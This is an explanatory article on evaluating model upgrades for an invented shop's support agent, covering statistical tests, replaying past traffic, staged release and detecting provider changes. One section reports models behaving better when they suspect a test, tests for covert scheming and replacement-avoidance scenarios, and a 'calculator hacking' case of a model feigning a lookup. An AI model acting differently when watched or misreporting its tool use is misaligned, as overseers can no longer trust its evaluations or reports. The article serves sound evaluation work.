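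Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school mathematics problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, it varied by 9.2 points.

If each cluster contains *m* tasks and the correlation between results in the same cluster is *r*, the standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Suppose the shop's 200 tasks are 40 conversations with five variants each, and the correlation between gains and losses within a cluster is 0.3. The factor is 2.2, so the 200 tasks provide about as much evidence as 91 unrelated ones. The standard error rises from 3.1 points to 4.5, and the interval for the new model's lead now runs from −4 to 14 points.

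Related tasks are not always so strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.74 in Qiu's mathematics problems, but typically about 0.03 among SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software project. Even so, 40 tasks from just two projects gave only as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random.

You can't reliably estimate how much clusters differ from a suite that has very few of them. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole clusters, the 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. Estimating the correlation within clusters from earlier results worked better. Data from ten earlier systems predicted the typical effect of clustering on 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. The shop can do the same with the task-by-task results of its past upgrades, if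 it has kept them and recorded which conversation each task came from.

### Small groups of tasks

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated test results with known true scores and found this approximation poor for small question sets. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

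For the shop's whole suite, the problem is minor. The *Wilson interval*, an alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single pass rate, puts the old model between 69% and 80%, almost the same range as before. The problem matters more when the shop looks at only part of the suite. Suppose 20 tasks test the identity check and the new model passes all of them. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent were certain never to fail. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, and a simple Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same range.

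An agent that skips the check in 10% of conversations would pass all 20 tasks about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that it skips the check in fewer than 1% of such conversations, the shop would need about 300 passes in a row on unrelated tasks.

Comparisons on a small set need the same care. Bowyer and colleagues provide a Bayesian method for paired results that gave accurate intervals where the usual paired formula didn't. McNemar's exact test also doesn't rely on the bell curve, so it remains valid with only a handful of flips, though it will rarely detect a change with so few.

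### Checking many categories

The shop labels its tasks with 12 categories, such as refunds, delivery and returns. It wants to test each category, because a higher total score can hide a drop in one of them. But if nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. An engineer who looks for the worst category will usually find a result that seems to need explaining.

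The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.4% for each category. A category with no gains would then need eight losses to count as worse, rather than the five that would be enough in a single one-sided test. A category of 16 or 17 tasks could lose a quarter of them without being flagged.

Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine categories. Pooling all the flips works best when a loss is spread across the suite. Calculating how often chance alone would produce a category as bad as the worst one works best when the loss is concentrated. Fisher's method, which combines the probabilities from all the categories, is a compromise. The three methods can disagree. For one compressed model, the pooled test gave a probability of 21%, while the other two gave about 1.4% and 1.3%. That could mean a real loss on one benchmark, but it may also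 be due to chance. Kübler and colleagues tested many models, and they report a loss if any of the three tests gives a probability below 5%, which could in the worst case triple the rate of false alarms.

The shop should treat a suspicious category as a lead. It can read the transcripts of the losses, then run fresh trials of that category on both models. The new results provide a fair test because the shop chose the category before seeing them. It should also fix the number of trials beforehand. If it keeps adding trials and stops as soon as the result is significant, its false alarm rate will be far above 5%.

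None of this applies to a fault that is unacceptable even once. If the transcript shows that the agent refunded a stranger, the shop knows that the new model can do this, and needs statistics only to estimate how often.

### "No difference found" and "no meaningful loss"

Suppose a smaller company runs 30 tasks on both models and gets three gains and three losses. The scores are equal, so the company reports no significant difference, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 points worse to 16 points better. The test was too small to detect anything but a very large change, and the smaller a suite is, the more likely it is to miss a bad upgrade. Kübler and colleagues similarly note that a model that barely passes their own test may still have lost some accuracy.

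A release decision usually needs evidence that the new model isn't meaningfully worse. Medical researchers need the same kind of evidence when a new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects than the standard one, and they use a *non-inferiority* test to get it. They set a margin in advance, which is the largest loss they would accept. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for the difference between the two drugs excludes any loss larger than the margin.

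The shop can calculate its margin from costs. Suppose the new model cuts the cost of a conversation from €0.20 to €0.05, and each failure costs €5 of staff time. Over 100 conversations the shop saves €15, which covers three extra failures. A loss of more than three percentage points would therefore cost more than the new model saves, assuming that the suite's mix of requests resembles real traffic.

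| Invented comparison | Difference | 95% interval | New model shown to be better? | Loss of more than three points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 3 gains, 3 losses | 0 | −16 to +16 | No | No |
| 200 tasks, 24 gains, 14 losses | +5 | −1 to +11 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 tasks, 70 gains, 100 losses | −1.5 | −2.8 to −0.2 | No, it is worse | Yes |

The shop's result is the middle one. The shop hasn't proved that the new model is better, but it can release the model because even the bottom of the interval is a loss of only one point. In the last comparison, the new model is significantly worse, but the loss is small enough that the saving justifies it. If the shop's tasks are really 40 conversations with five variants each, though, the bottom of its interval falls to −3.9, and the shop needs more evidence before it can release the model on these grounds.

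The shop has to set the margin before it sees any results. Otherwise, an engineer who wants the upgrade can choose a margin just below the interval and find a reason to defend it. Different parts of the suite also need different margins. For example, no saving would justify a higher rate of refunds to strangers.

Ruling out a small loss takes many tasks. If the two models are equally good and 19% of tasks flip, the shop needs about 1,660 tasks for an 80% chance of passing with a three-point margin. On a stable regression set where only 4% of tasks flip, about 350 are enough. Failing to rule out the loss doesn't show that the new model is worse, and running more tasks or trials may resolve the uncertainty.

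Four upgrades in a row could also each lose two points and still pass, leaving the product eight points worse. A fixed minimum score, like the thresholds that Chishti and colleagues propose, prevents this. They don't specify how to allow for chance, but one reasonable rule is to compare the minimum with the bottom of the interval instead of the score itself. Under that rule, an agent that passes 97 of 100 database tasks would miss their example threshold of 95%, because its Wilson interval starts at 91.5%.

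### Running fewer tests

Five trials of the shop's 200 tasks cost €200 at €0.20 a conversation, so the shop has little reason to economise when testing an upgrade. A programming agent may work on a single task for an hour, and its makers may want to test every change to a prompt. They can save a lot by choosing which tasks to run.

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping tasks that are unlikely to flip between pass and fail, since these add cost but no information about which model is better. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found that it always passed or always failed nearly half of them. In two later comparisons with compressed versions of the same model, the remaining questions accounted for 86% and 89% of the flips. Dropping such tasks is sensible for small changes but riskier with a new model, which may solve tasks that the old one always failed or fail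 on a format that the old one always got right.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) choose tasks by how the agent behaves. Their system measures ten features of each transcript from the old version, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent edits the same file. It then divides the suite into slices, which are small groups of tasks with similar features and mostly the same result. After a change, it runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version, estimates which slices are most likely to have got worse, and prioritizes those.

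Muse and colleagues tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which their system typically divided into 52 slices. The first step therefore uses between 52 and 208 tasks instead of 500. Testing slices in the resulting order found the worsened ones sooner than testing them in random order, for changes of both model and prompt. However, random order is a weak baseline, and the system must learn from the results of past changes, which a company with a new suite won't have.

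When the model changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but seven of the 52 slices got worse. Muse and colleagues count any rise in failures as worse, with no allowance for chance, and a slice may hold as few as five tasks. The system also builds slices whose old results nearly all agree, so if the old model happened to pass every task in a slice, that slice can only stay level or get worse. Rerunning the old model would show how much of the change is noise, as it would for a capability set chosen from the old model's failures.

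Tasks selected in this way help find faults quickly, but their pass rate doesn't estimate the product's success rate, because the system deliberately selected tasks likely to reveal faults. A company that needs an estimate from fewer tasks should draw a random sample of its tasks, or of whole clusters if the tasks are related, and accept a wider interval. It could use the selected tasks for everyday prompt changes and save the full suite for a new model.

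## Replaying real traffic, releasing in stages and catching unannounced changes

Suppose the invented shop's new model has done well on the 200 tasks. Customers have 10,000 conversations a month with the agent, and some will ask for things that nobody thought to test. Before release, the shop can use its past conversations as a much larger test. It can then release the model to a few customers first. After that, it has to watch for changes that the provider makes without announcing them.

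### Replaying past conversations

Replay means giving a new model past user conversations and examining the replies it would have given. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
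2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Settle the list and the graders, then count how often each misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 misbehaviours, such as lying about tool results or helping with violent crime, and used GPT-5 as the judge model. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out all traffic from companies that build on OpenAI's models, so the forecasts are weak evidence about a product like the shop's agent, and the shop would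 have to replay its own conversations.

OpenAI compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing test set of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. Many companies build their suites in much the same way. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). In three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed, all concerning extremist content, neither model had given an unsafe reply to any of the chosen prompts, so the test couldn't show a change. When small changes are included, replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

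Forecasting the exact rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Some forecasts were far worse. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

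Replay's forecasts also need to be more accurate than a guess that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours and showed no advantage overall. They were more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A team doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so it can't use replay only where it works best. The forecasts also weren't made entirely in advance, because the researchers improved their system after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the results.

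To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Since the model and conversations were unchanged, any difference between the replayed and real results had to come from the replay system. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The shop can run the same check by replaying its old model first. If the old model asks for an order number in 20% of real replies but 35% of replayed ones, the replay is inaccurate, and a similar figure for the new model would be weak evidence of a change.

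OpenAI says its approach can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The limit depends on the size of the sample. If the shop replays one message from each of 10,000 conversations, a fault that affects one reply in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing. A fault would have to affect about three replies in 10,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The shop therefore still needs tests designed to check for rare and serious faults, such as refunding a stranger.

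A company that has no past conversations could try public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, to forecast how often a model would misbehave. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most closely linked to agents' work as for the others, so a new shop would learn little from WildChat about how its agent will use a refund tool.

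### What old conversations leave out

An agent in a replay mustn't have access to the real refund tool, or it could pay customers a second time. A copy of today's database won't work either, because it shows that the customer with the cracked kettle already has her refund. The shop has to restore the order to its state when she wrote.

Replaying real traffic is much harder for a programming agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tools' results and tested this on about 120,000 programming sessions by its own staff. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only network services. A second model was shown a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation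 in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The result is impressive, but the simulator and the detector were both based on GPT-5.4, and a different detector might notice other flaws. Simulated output can also be believable but wrong. If a simulated order lookup returns a plausible delivery date that is five weeks too early, a good agent will refuse the refund and appear to have made a mistake.

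A more basic problem is that the customer's next recorded message may not fit the new model's reply. Suppose the old model asked a customer for her order number and she answered "48213". If the new model instead asks whether she would like a replacement, her recorded answer makes no sense, and nobody knows what she would have said. Replay therefore normally stops after one reply.

A simulated customer could continue the conversation, but the replay would then depend on how realistic that customer was. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is reassuring for faults that appear in a single reply, but the shop mostly wants to know whether the customer has her refund after eight messages, and the experiments didn't measure outcomes like that.

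The part of the conversation that the replay keeps includes the old model's replies, so the new model has to continue from text it might never have written. Customers' requests also change. People may bring more complicated disputes to a new model that handles them well, and during the Christmas rush they will ask questions that nobody asked in June. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers suggest that the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts.

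### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model each transcript and asked whether it came from a test or real use. They had a judge model search GPT-5.2's private reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be checking or scoring its work. They also counted how often that reasoning stated outright that the model was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. The reasoning did so in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 27% of tests for covert scheming. The table gives the results of the other two measures.

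| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench programming tasks | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for covert scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests that tempt the model to cheat | 100% | 76% |

The detector relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The second column is better evidence that GPT-5.2 thought about oversight while working, because the first shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked.

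Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, compares public tests with private ones. Meta used a judge model to check Muse Spark's reasoning for any suggestion that its alignment was being tested. The average rate was 17.6% on public tests and 1.0% on internal tests that Meta hadn't discussed publicly. Meta suggests that Muse Spark's training data may have included material about the public tests, or that the internal tests seemed more realistic.

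This is encouraging for companies that keep their tasks private, but the comparison is imperfect because the public tests included scenarios about lying and cheating, while the internal ones covered flattery and unclear requests, which come up in ordinary conversation. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives an average of 27.9% for the next version, with a range from 0.8% on the internal flattery test to 75% on a scenario in which the model can avoid replacement only by doing harm. On MASK, a public honesty test, the rate was 6.5%. Whether a scenario is artificial therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is public. Both of Meta's figures are lower bounds, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

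Muse Spark sometimes behaved better when it suspected a test. In the first report, Meta found that suspicion was associated with a statistically significant difference in behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. On questions that Muse Spark should have declined to answer, it declined 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% of the time otherwise. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the improvement, because an obvious trick question is both easier to recognise as a test and easier to get right.

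If the effect is real, it could distort an upgrade decision. Suppose two models both pass 90% of tasks when they suspect a test and 70% when they don't. The old model suspects a test in 5% of the shop's tasks and the new one in 40%. The old model will score 71% and the new one 78%, but customers will notice no difference. Newer models may well suspect tests more often. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos mentioned being tested more often than the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

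The shop can use OpenAI's method to check its own suite by mixing 100 transcripts from the suite with 100 real ones and asking a model to tell them apart. If the model succeeds, its explanations will probably reveal which details distinguish the tests from real conversations. Perhaps every test customer is called Anna, or every order number ends in three zeros. The shop can easily change these details and then repeat the check.

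### Releasing to a few customers first

Some models don't reach customers. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. When a model passes its tests, its makers often start with a limited release. Meta gave Muse Spark 1.1 to a small number of outside users before launch, and Anthropic sends changes to small "canary" groups first.

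The shop might give its new model to 5% of customers, who have about 500 conversations a month. That is enough to reveal crashes, slow replies, unexpected bills and frequent faults. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 is almost certain to appear within a month, though somebody still has to recognise it. A fault that affects one in 1,000 has a 39% chance of appearing in that time. A limited release mainly reduces the number of people a fault can harm before the shop finds it.

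An *A/B test* compares two versions on live traffic. The shop randomly assigns customers to the old or the new model. Both groups use the product during the same weeks, so a sale or a postal strike affects them alike. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a model, because otherwise someone who returns the next day could get a different one. It then compares outcomes such as how many people in each group complained, asked for a human or wrote again about the same problem.

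An A/B test captures what a replay leaves out, because real customers respond to the new model. But it needs a lot of traffic to show small effects. Suppose 3% of conversations lead to a complaint. Detecting an increase to 6% with 80% power takes about 750 conversations per group, which the shop gets in less than a week. Detecting a fall to 2.5% takes about 16,800 per group, or more than three months of the shop's entire traffic. A private suite can avoid the variation between customers' problems by comparing the two models on the same tasks.

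The result of an A/B test also depends on what it measures. A fault that users enjoy can improve the result, as happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering, and customers who receive refunds they aren't entitled to won't complain. To catch such faults, the shop has to grade a sample of conversations from both groups.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It works only if the shop has kept the old prompt and settings and the provider still offers the old model. It can't recover a refund the agent has already sent. The shop should decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, for example a single refund without an identity check or a doubling of requests for a human. Otherwise, people will argue over whether the figures are bad enough while customers keep using the faulty version.

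| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Faults that show in one reply, including kinds nobody had listed | Customers' responses, faults that depend on live tools, very rare faults |
| Limited release | Crashes, delays, high costs and frequent faults | Small changes in quality |
| A/B test | Differences in what customers do | Faults that customers like or don't notice |
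| Rollback | Whether a problem stops when the old version returns | Problems with another cause, which may end at the same time by coincidence |

### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

A model that a company tested carefully before release can still give worse replies months later, because the provider's servers also affect the replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025 without any change to the models.

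The first began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

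Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people were badly affected while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of misdirected requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an answer to an English prompt might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

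The other came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote that part of the software and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates the software into instructions for the chip. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests the server was handling together and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.

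Anthropic corrected the setting on 2 September and the routing on 4 September, but the routing fix didn't reach all of its own services until 16 September. It undid the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce that fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had used canary groups. It says the evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a wrong token breaks a line of code, an agent may see the error message, repair the line and still pass the task. A pass-or-fail grade doesn't show that the session was slower and clumsier for the user.

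The small share of affected requests would also have hidden the problem. If a misdirected request makes a task 30 percentage points more likely to fail, and each task needs one request, the shop's pass rate falls by about a quarter of a point when 0.8% of requests are affected and by almost five points when 16% are. If 25 of the 200 tasks come out differently when the shop reruns an unchanged model, it can reliably detect a drop of about seven points with one run before and one after, or about three points with five runs before and five after. Under these assumptions, the shop could have detected the worst hour with five runs, but only if it had happened to run them in that hour.

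Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to tell apart from the usual complaints. Reports increased sharply on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change in routing. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad replies. A test on a separate, correctly configured server would not have found the routing error. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

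### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 came from the product itself and did not affect Anthropic's API. A company that sent requests directly to the model would have found nothing wrong, but one that built on Anthropic's ready-made agent software would have had the same faults as Claude Code's users.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort level because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic told users about the change and later made the setting easier to find. Most people stayed with the default, but their complaints showed that they weren't content with it.

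The change behind the idle-session fault was supposed to save money by clearing the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned after a long pause. Instead, the program kept clearing it, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped the service from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A team that monitored only answer quality could have missed the change in usage.

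Anthropic's own use of the product didn't reveal the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related code. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

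The shop's suite could easily have the same gap. Its test runner finishes each conversation within a few minutes, but a real customer may ask about a refund, go to lunch and return two hours later. The shop needs at least a few tasks that include a pause like that.

The third change was a line in Claude Code's standing instructions. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

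Anthropic didn't need strong proof before withdrawing one line, because the drop appeared in both models and withdrawing the line had almost no downside. One drop among many evaluations could still be chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how large the margin of error was.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the instructions. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have. Changes that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a waiting period in which problems can surface.

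### Detecting unannounced changes from outside

A customer of a model provider can't inspect the servers but can send the same requests repeatedly and see whether the replies change. The simplest way is to rerun part of the private suite on a schedule. If a conversation costs €0.20, running 40 regression tasks once a day costs the shop about €2,900 a year, and running all 200 tasks five times a day would cost €73,000. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a small project that tested five models four times a day on a fixed benchmark, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

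Pass-or-fail grades also discard most of the information in a reply, so a model can change its wording completely and still pass every task. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares the text of two sets of replies to test whether they could have come from the same model.

Suppose the shop asks "Can I return an opened kettle?" ten times in March and ten times in June. For each pair of replies, it counts how many of the first 50 positions contain the same token. Two March replies match in 30 positions on average, and so do two June replies, but a March reply and a June reply match in only 22. The test statistic is the average match within each set minus twice the average match between them, or 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. To see whether chance could explain this, the shop shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups of ten 1,000 times and recalculates the statistic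 each time. If only ten shuffles give 16 or more, an unchanged model would produce a result this high about 1% of the time, so the model has probably changed.

Gao and colleagues tested the method with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. The changes they tried included watermarking, which adds a hidden pattern to the text, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method's median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they used it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published models. Each check cost less than $1.

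*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that for smaller models, the method's detection rate for quantization was usually barely above its false-alarm rate. The method could also report a difference when two services ran the same model with different software. Such an alarm may still be useful to a customer who only wants to know whether replies have changed, but it isn't evidence that the provider has substituted a cheaper model. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which compares a service's replies with those of a reference model run on the customer's own computers. Customers can't run this test on models such as Claude, whose weights aren't public.

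More recent methods are much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, which show the probability a model assigned to each possible next token. They send the model the letter "x", request a one-token reply and compare the average probabilities over time. This method can detect a single step of additional training. Taking one sample an hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for a set of 100 multiple-choice questions.

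The team checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. None affected the 19 OpenAI services in the sample. No provider confirmed any specific change, so the number of false alarms is unknown, though one provider, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method works only on services that reveal log probabilities. Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

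*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. The method uses *border inputs*, prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. At a temperature close to zero, a model nearly always picks the top token, but when two are tied, it picks each about half the time until a tiny change in the model breaks the tie.

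This is so sensitive because a low temperature magnifies small differences between token scores. A model gives each token a score, and when two tokens lead, the chance of picking the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)), where *d* is the first token's score minus the second's and *T* is the temperature. Suppose an update changes *d* from 0 to 0.01. The chance of picking the first token rises from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, too little to notice, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001.

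To find border inputs, the researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They later send the chosen prompts again and compare the answers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only the text of replies, but each service needs its own border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids that step by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model, before and after a change.

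These tests would have missed some of Anthropic's problems. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a sample of 250 replies would have contained only about two affected ones. The Claude Code faults lay outside the model service, so no test of that service would have found them. The shop therefore needs to run its own suite on the whole product as well as these tests on the provider's service.

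The cheap tests can also be too sensitive: they may react to new hardware that makes no difference to customers. They also can't show whether a change is for the better. Frequent testing adds false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year, while a rate of 0.1% would mean roughly one every three years. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their log-probability test as a first alarm that leads to a closer investigation.

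To investigate, the shop would run the full suite five times, which costs €200, and compare the results with those stored before the alarm. If the pass rate has fallen, an engineer can read the tasks whose results changed and send the provider a few that fail repeatedly, with dates and model names. Anthropic says specific examples from users helped it isolate the faults of 2025.

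## What private suites have recorded over successive models, and how they are renewed

A company that runs its suite at every upgrade builds a record of how much each new model has helped its product. Few companies publish theirs. ZeroPath, a security company, saw almost no change while public benchmark scores rose. XBOW, another security company, saw a large jump where the model's maker had found none. At Qodo, which sells AI code review, the tests failed to detect an improvement until the company built new ones. All three have products to sell, and outsiders can't rerun any of the tests.

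### ZeroPath's flat results

ZeroPath's tool scans software for security flaws. *On Recent AI Model Progress*, by its co-founder Valentine (2025), reports that when the company replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, its internal tests immediately began to saturate. The tool also wrote better descriptions of the flaws it found. Public benchmark scores kept rising over the following months, but scores on ZeroPath's tests rose only a little with the next version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and even less with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the test scores or to the developers' ability to find new bugs. The scanner still improved a lot in that time, through ordinary engineering. Other founders of AI start-ups told Valentine much the same about their own products.

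The essay gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how flat the results were. Valentine didn't mention the small gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first version, but added it after readers asked questions.

Valentine suspected that AI companies were training on benchmark answers, but guessed that this was only part of the explanation. Most benchmarks also resembled school exams, with short, self-contained puzzles, while ZeroPath's tool has to navigate a large body of code. In addition, ZeroPath's customers already have more security alerts than they can handle, so they want to hear only about flaws that an attacker could reach. Models told to report only those flaws did so inconsistently and kept reporting possible problems, which Valentine attributes to training that rewards sounding clever in conversation. A more capable model with the same habit might do no better on ZeroPath's tests.

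Readers of the forum version, *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, suggested other explanations. One asked whether models had no room left to improve on the suite, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already begun to saturate. Saturation could explain much of the flat record, and a single published score might have settled the question. But it doesn't explain why the developers got no better at finding new bugs, a task with no such ceiling. Valentine also said in the discussion that the tool still fell short of human professionals, so it had plenty of room to improve.

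The same reader asked how much effort ZeroPath had spent adapting its harness to each new model. A harness tuned for an older model gives that model an advantage. Another reader, who worked on a similar security product, had seen the same pattern and admitted that their team hadn't yet seriously optimised its prompts for OpenAI's reasoning models. So neither company could rule out that poorly adapted prompts or harnesses were hiding an improvement in the newer models.

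In a third reply, someone who runs evaluations at OpenAI said the evidence was overwhelming for large gains in mathematics and tightly defined programming, but weaker for broader improvement. If so, public benchmarks and ZeroPath's tests could both have been accurate, because they measured different work.

Leaked answers are a weaker explanation. One reader pointed to a leaderboard from Kagi, a search company that says it keeps its test questions offline. The scores are consistent with a 62-question test on which GPT-4.5 answered 43 correctly and GPT-4o answered 30, so newer models were improving on questions they had probably not seen. On the same test, GPT-4o answered three more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap that could easily be chance. But ZeroPath had seen its largest gain when it switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so scores on short questions were evidently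 a poor guide to how well a model would do ZeroPath's work.

Some time after November 2025, a reader asked whether the author's experience had changed since the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The reply was "Completely different", with the vulnerabilities "we're finding" with OpenAI's latest Codex models described as "crazy". Valentine very probably wrote it, since the question was put to the author and "we're finding" suggests someone on a team that finds vulnerabilities. The reply gives no figures and doesn't mention the internal tests.

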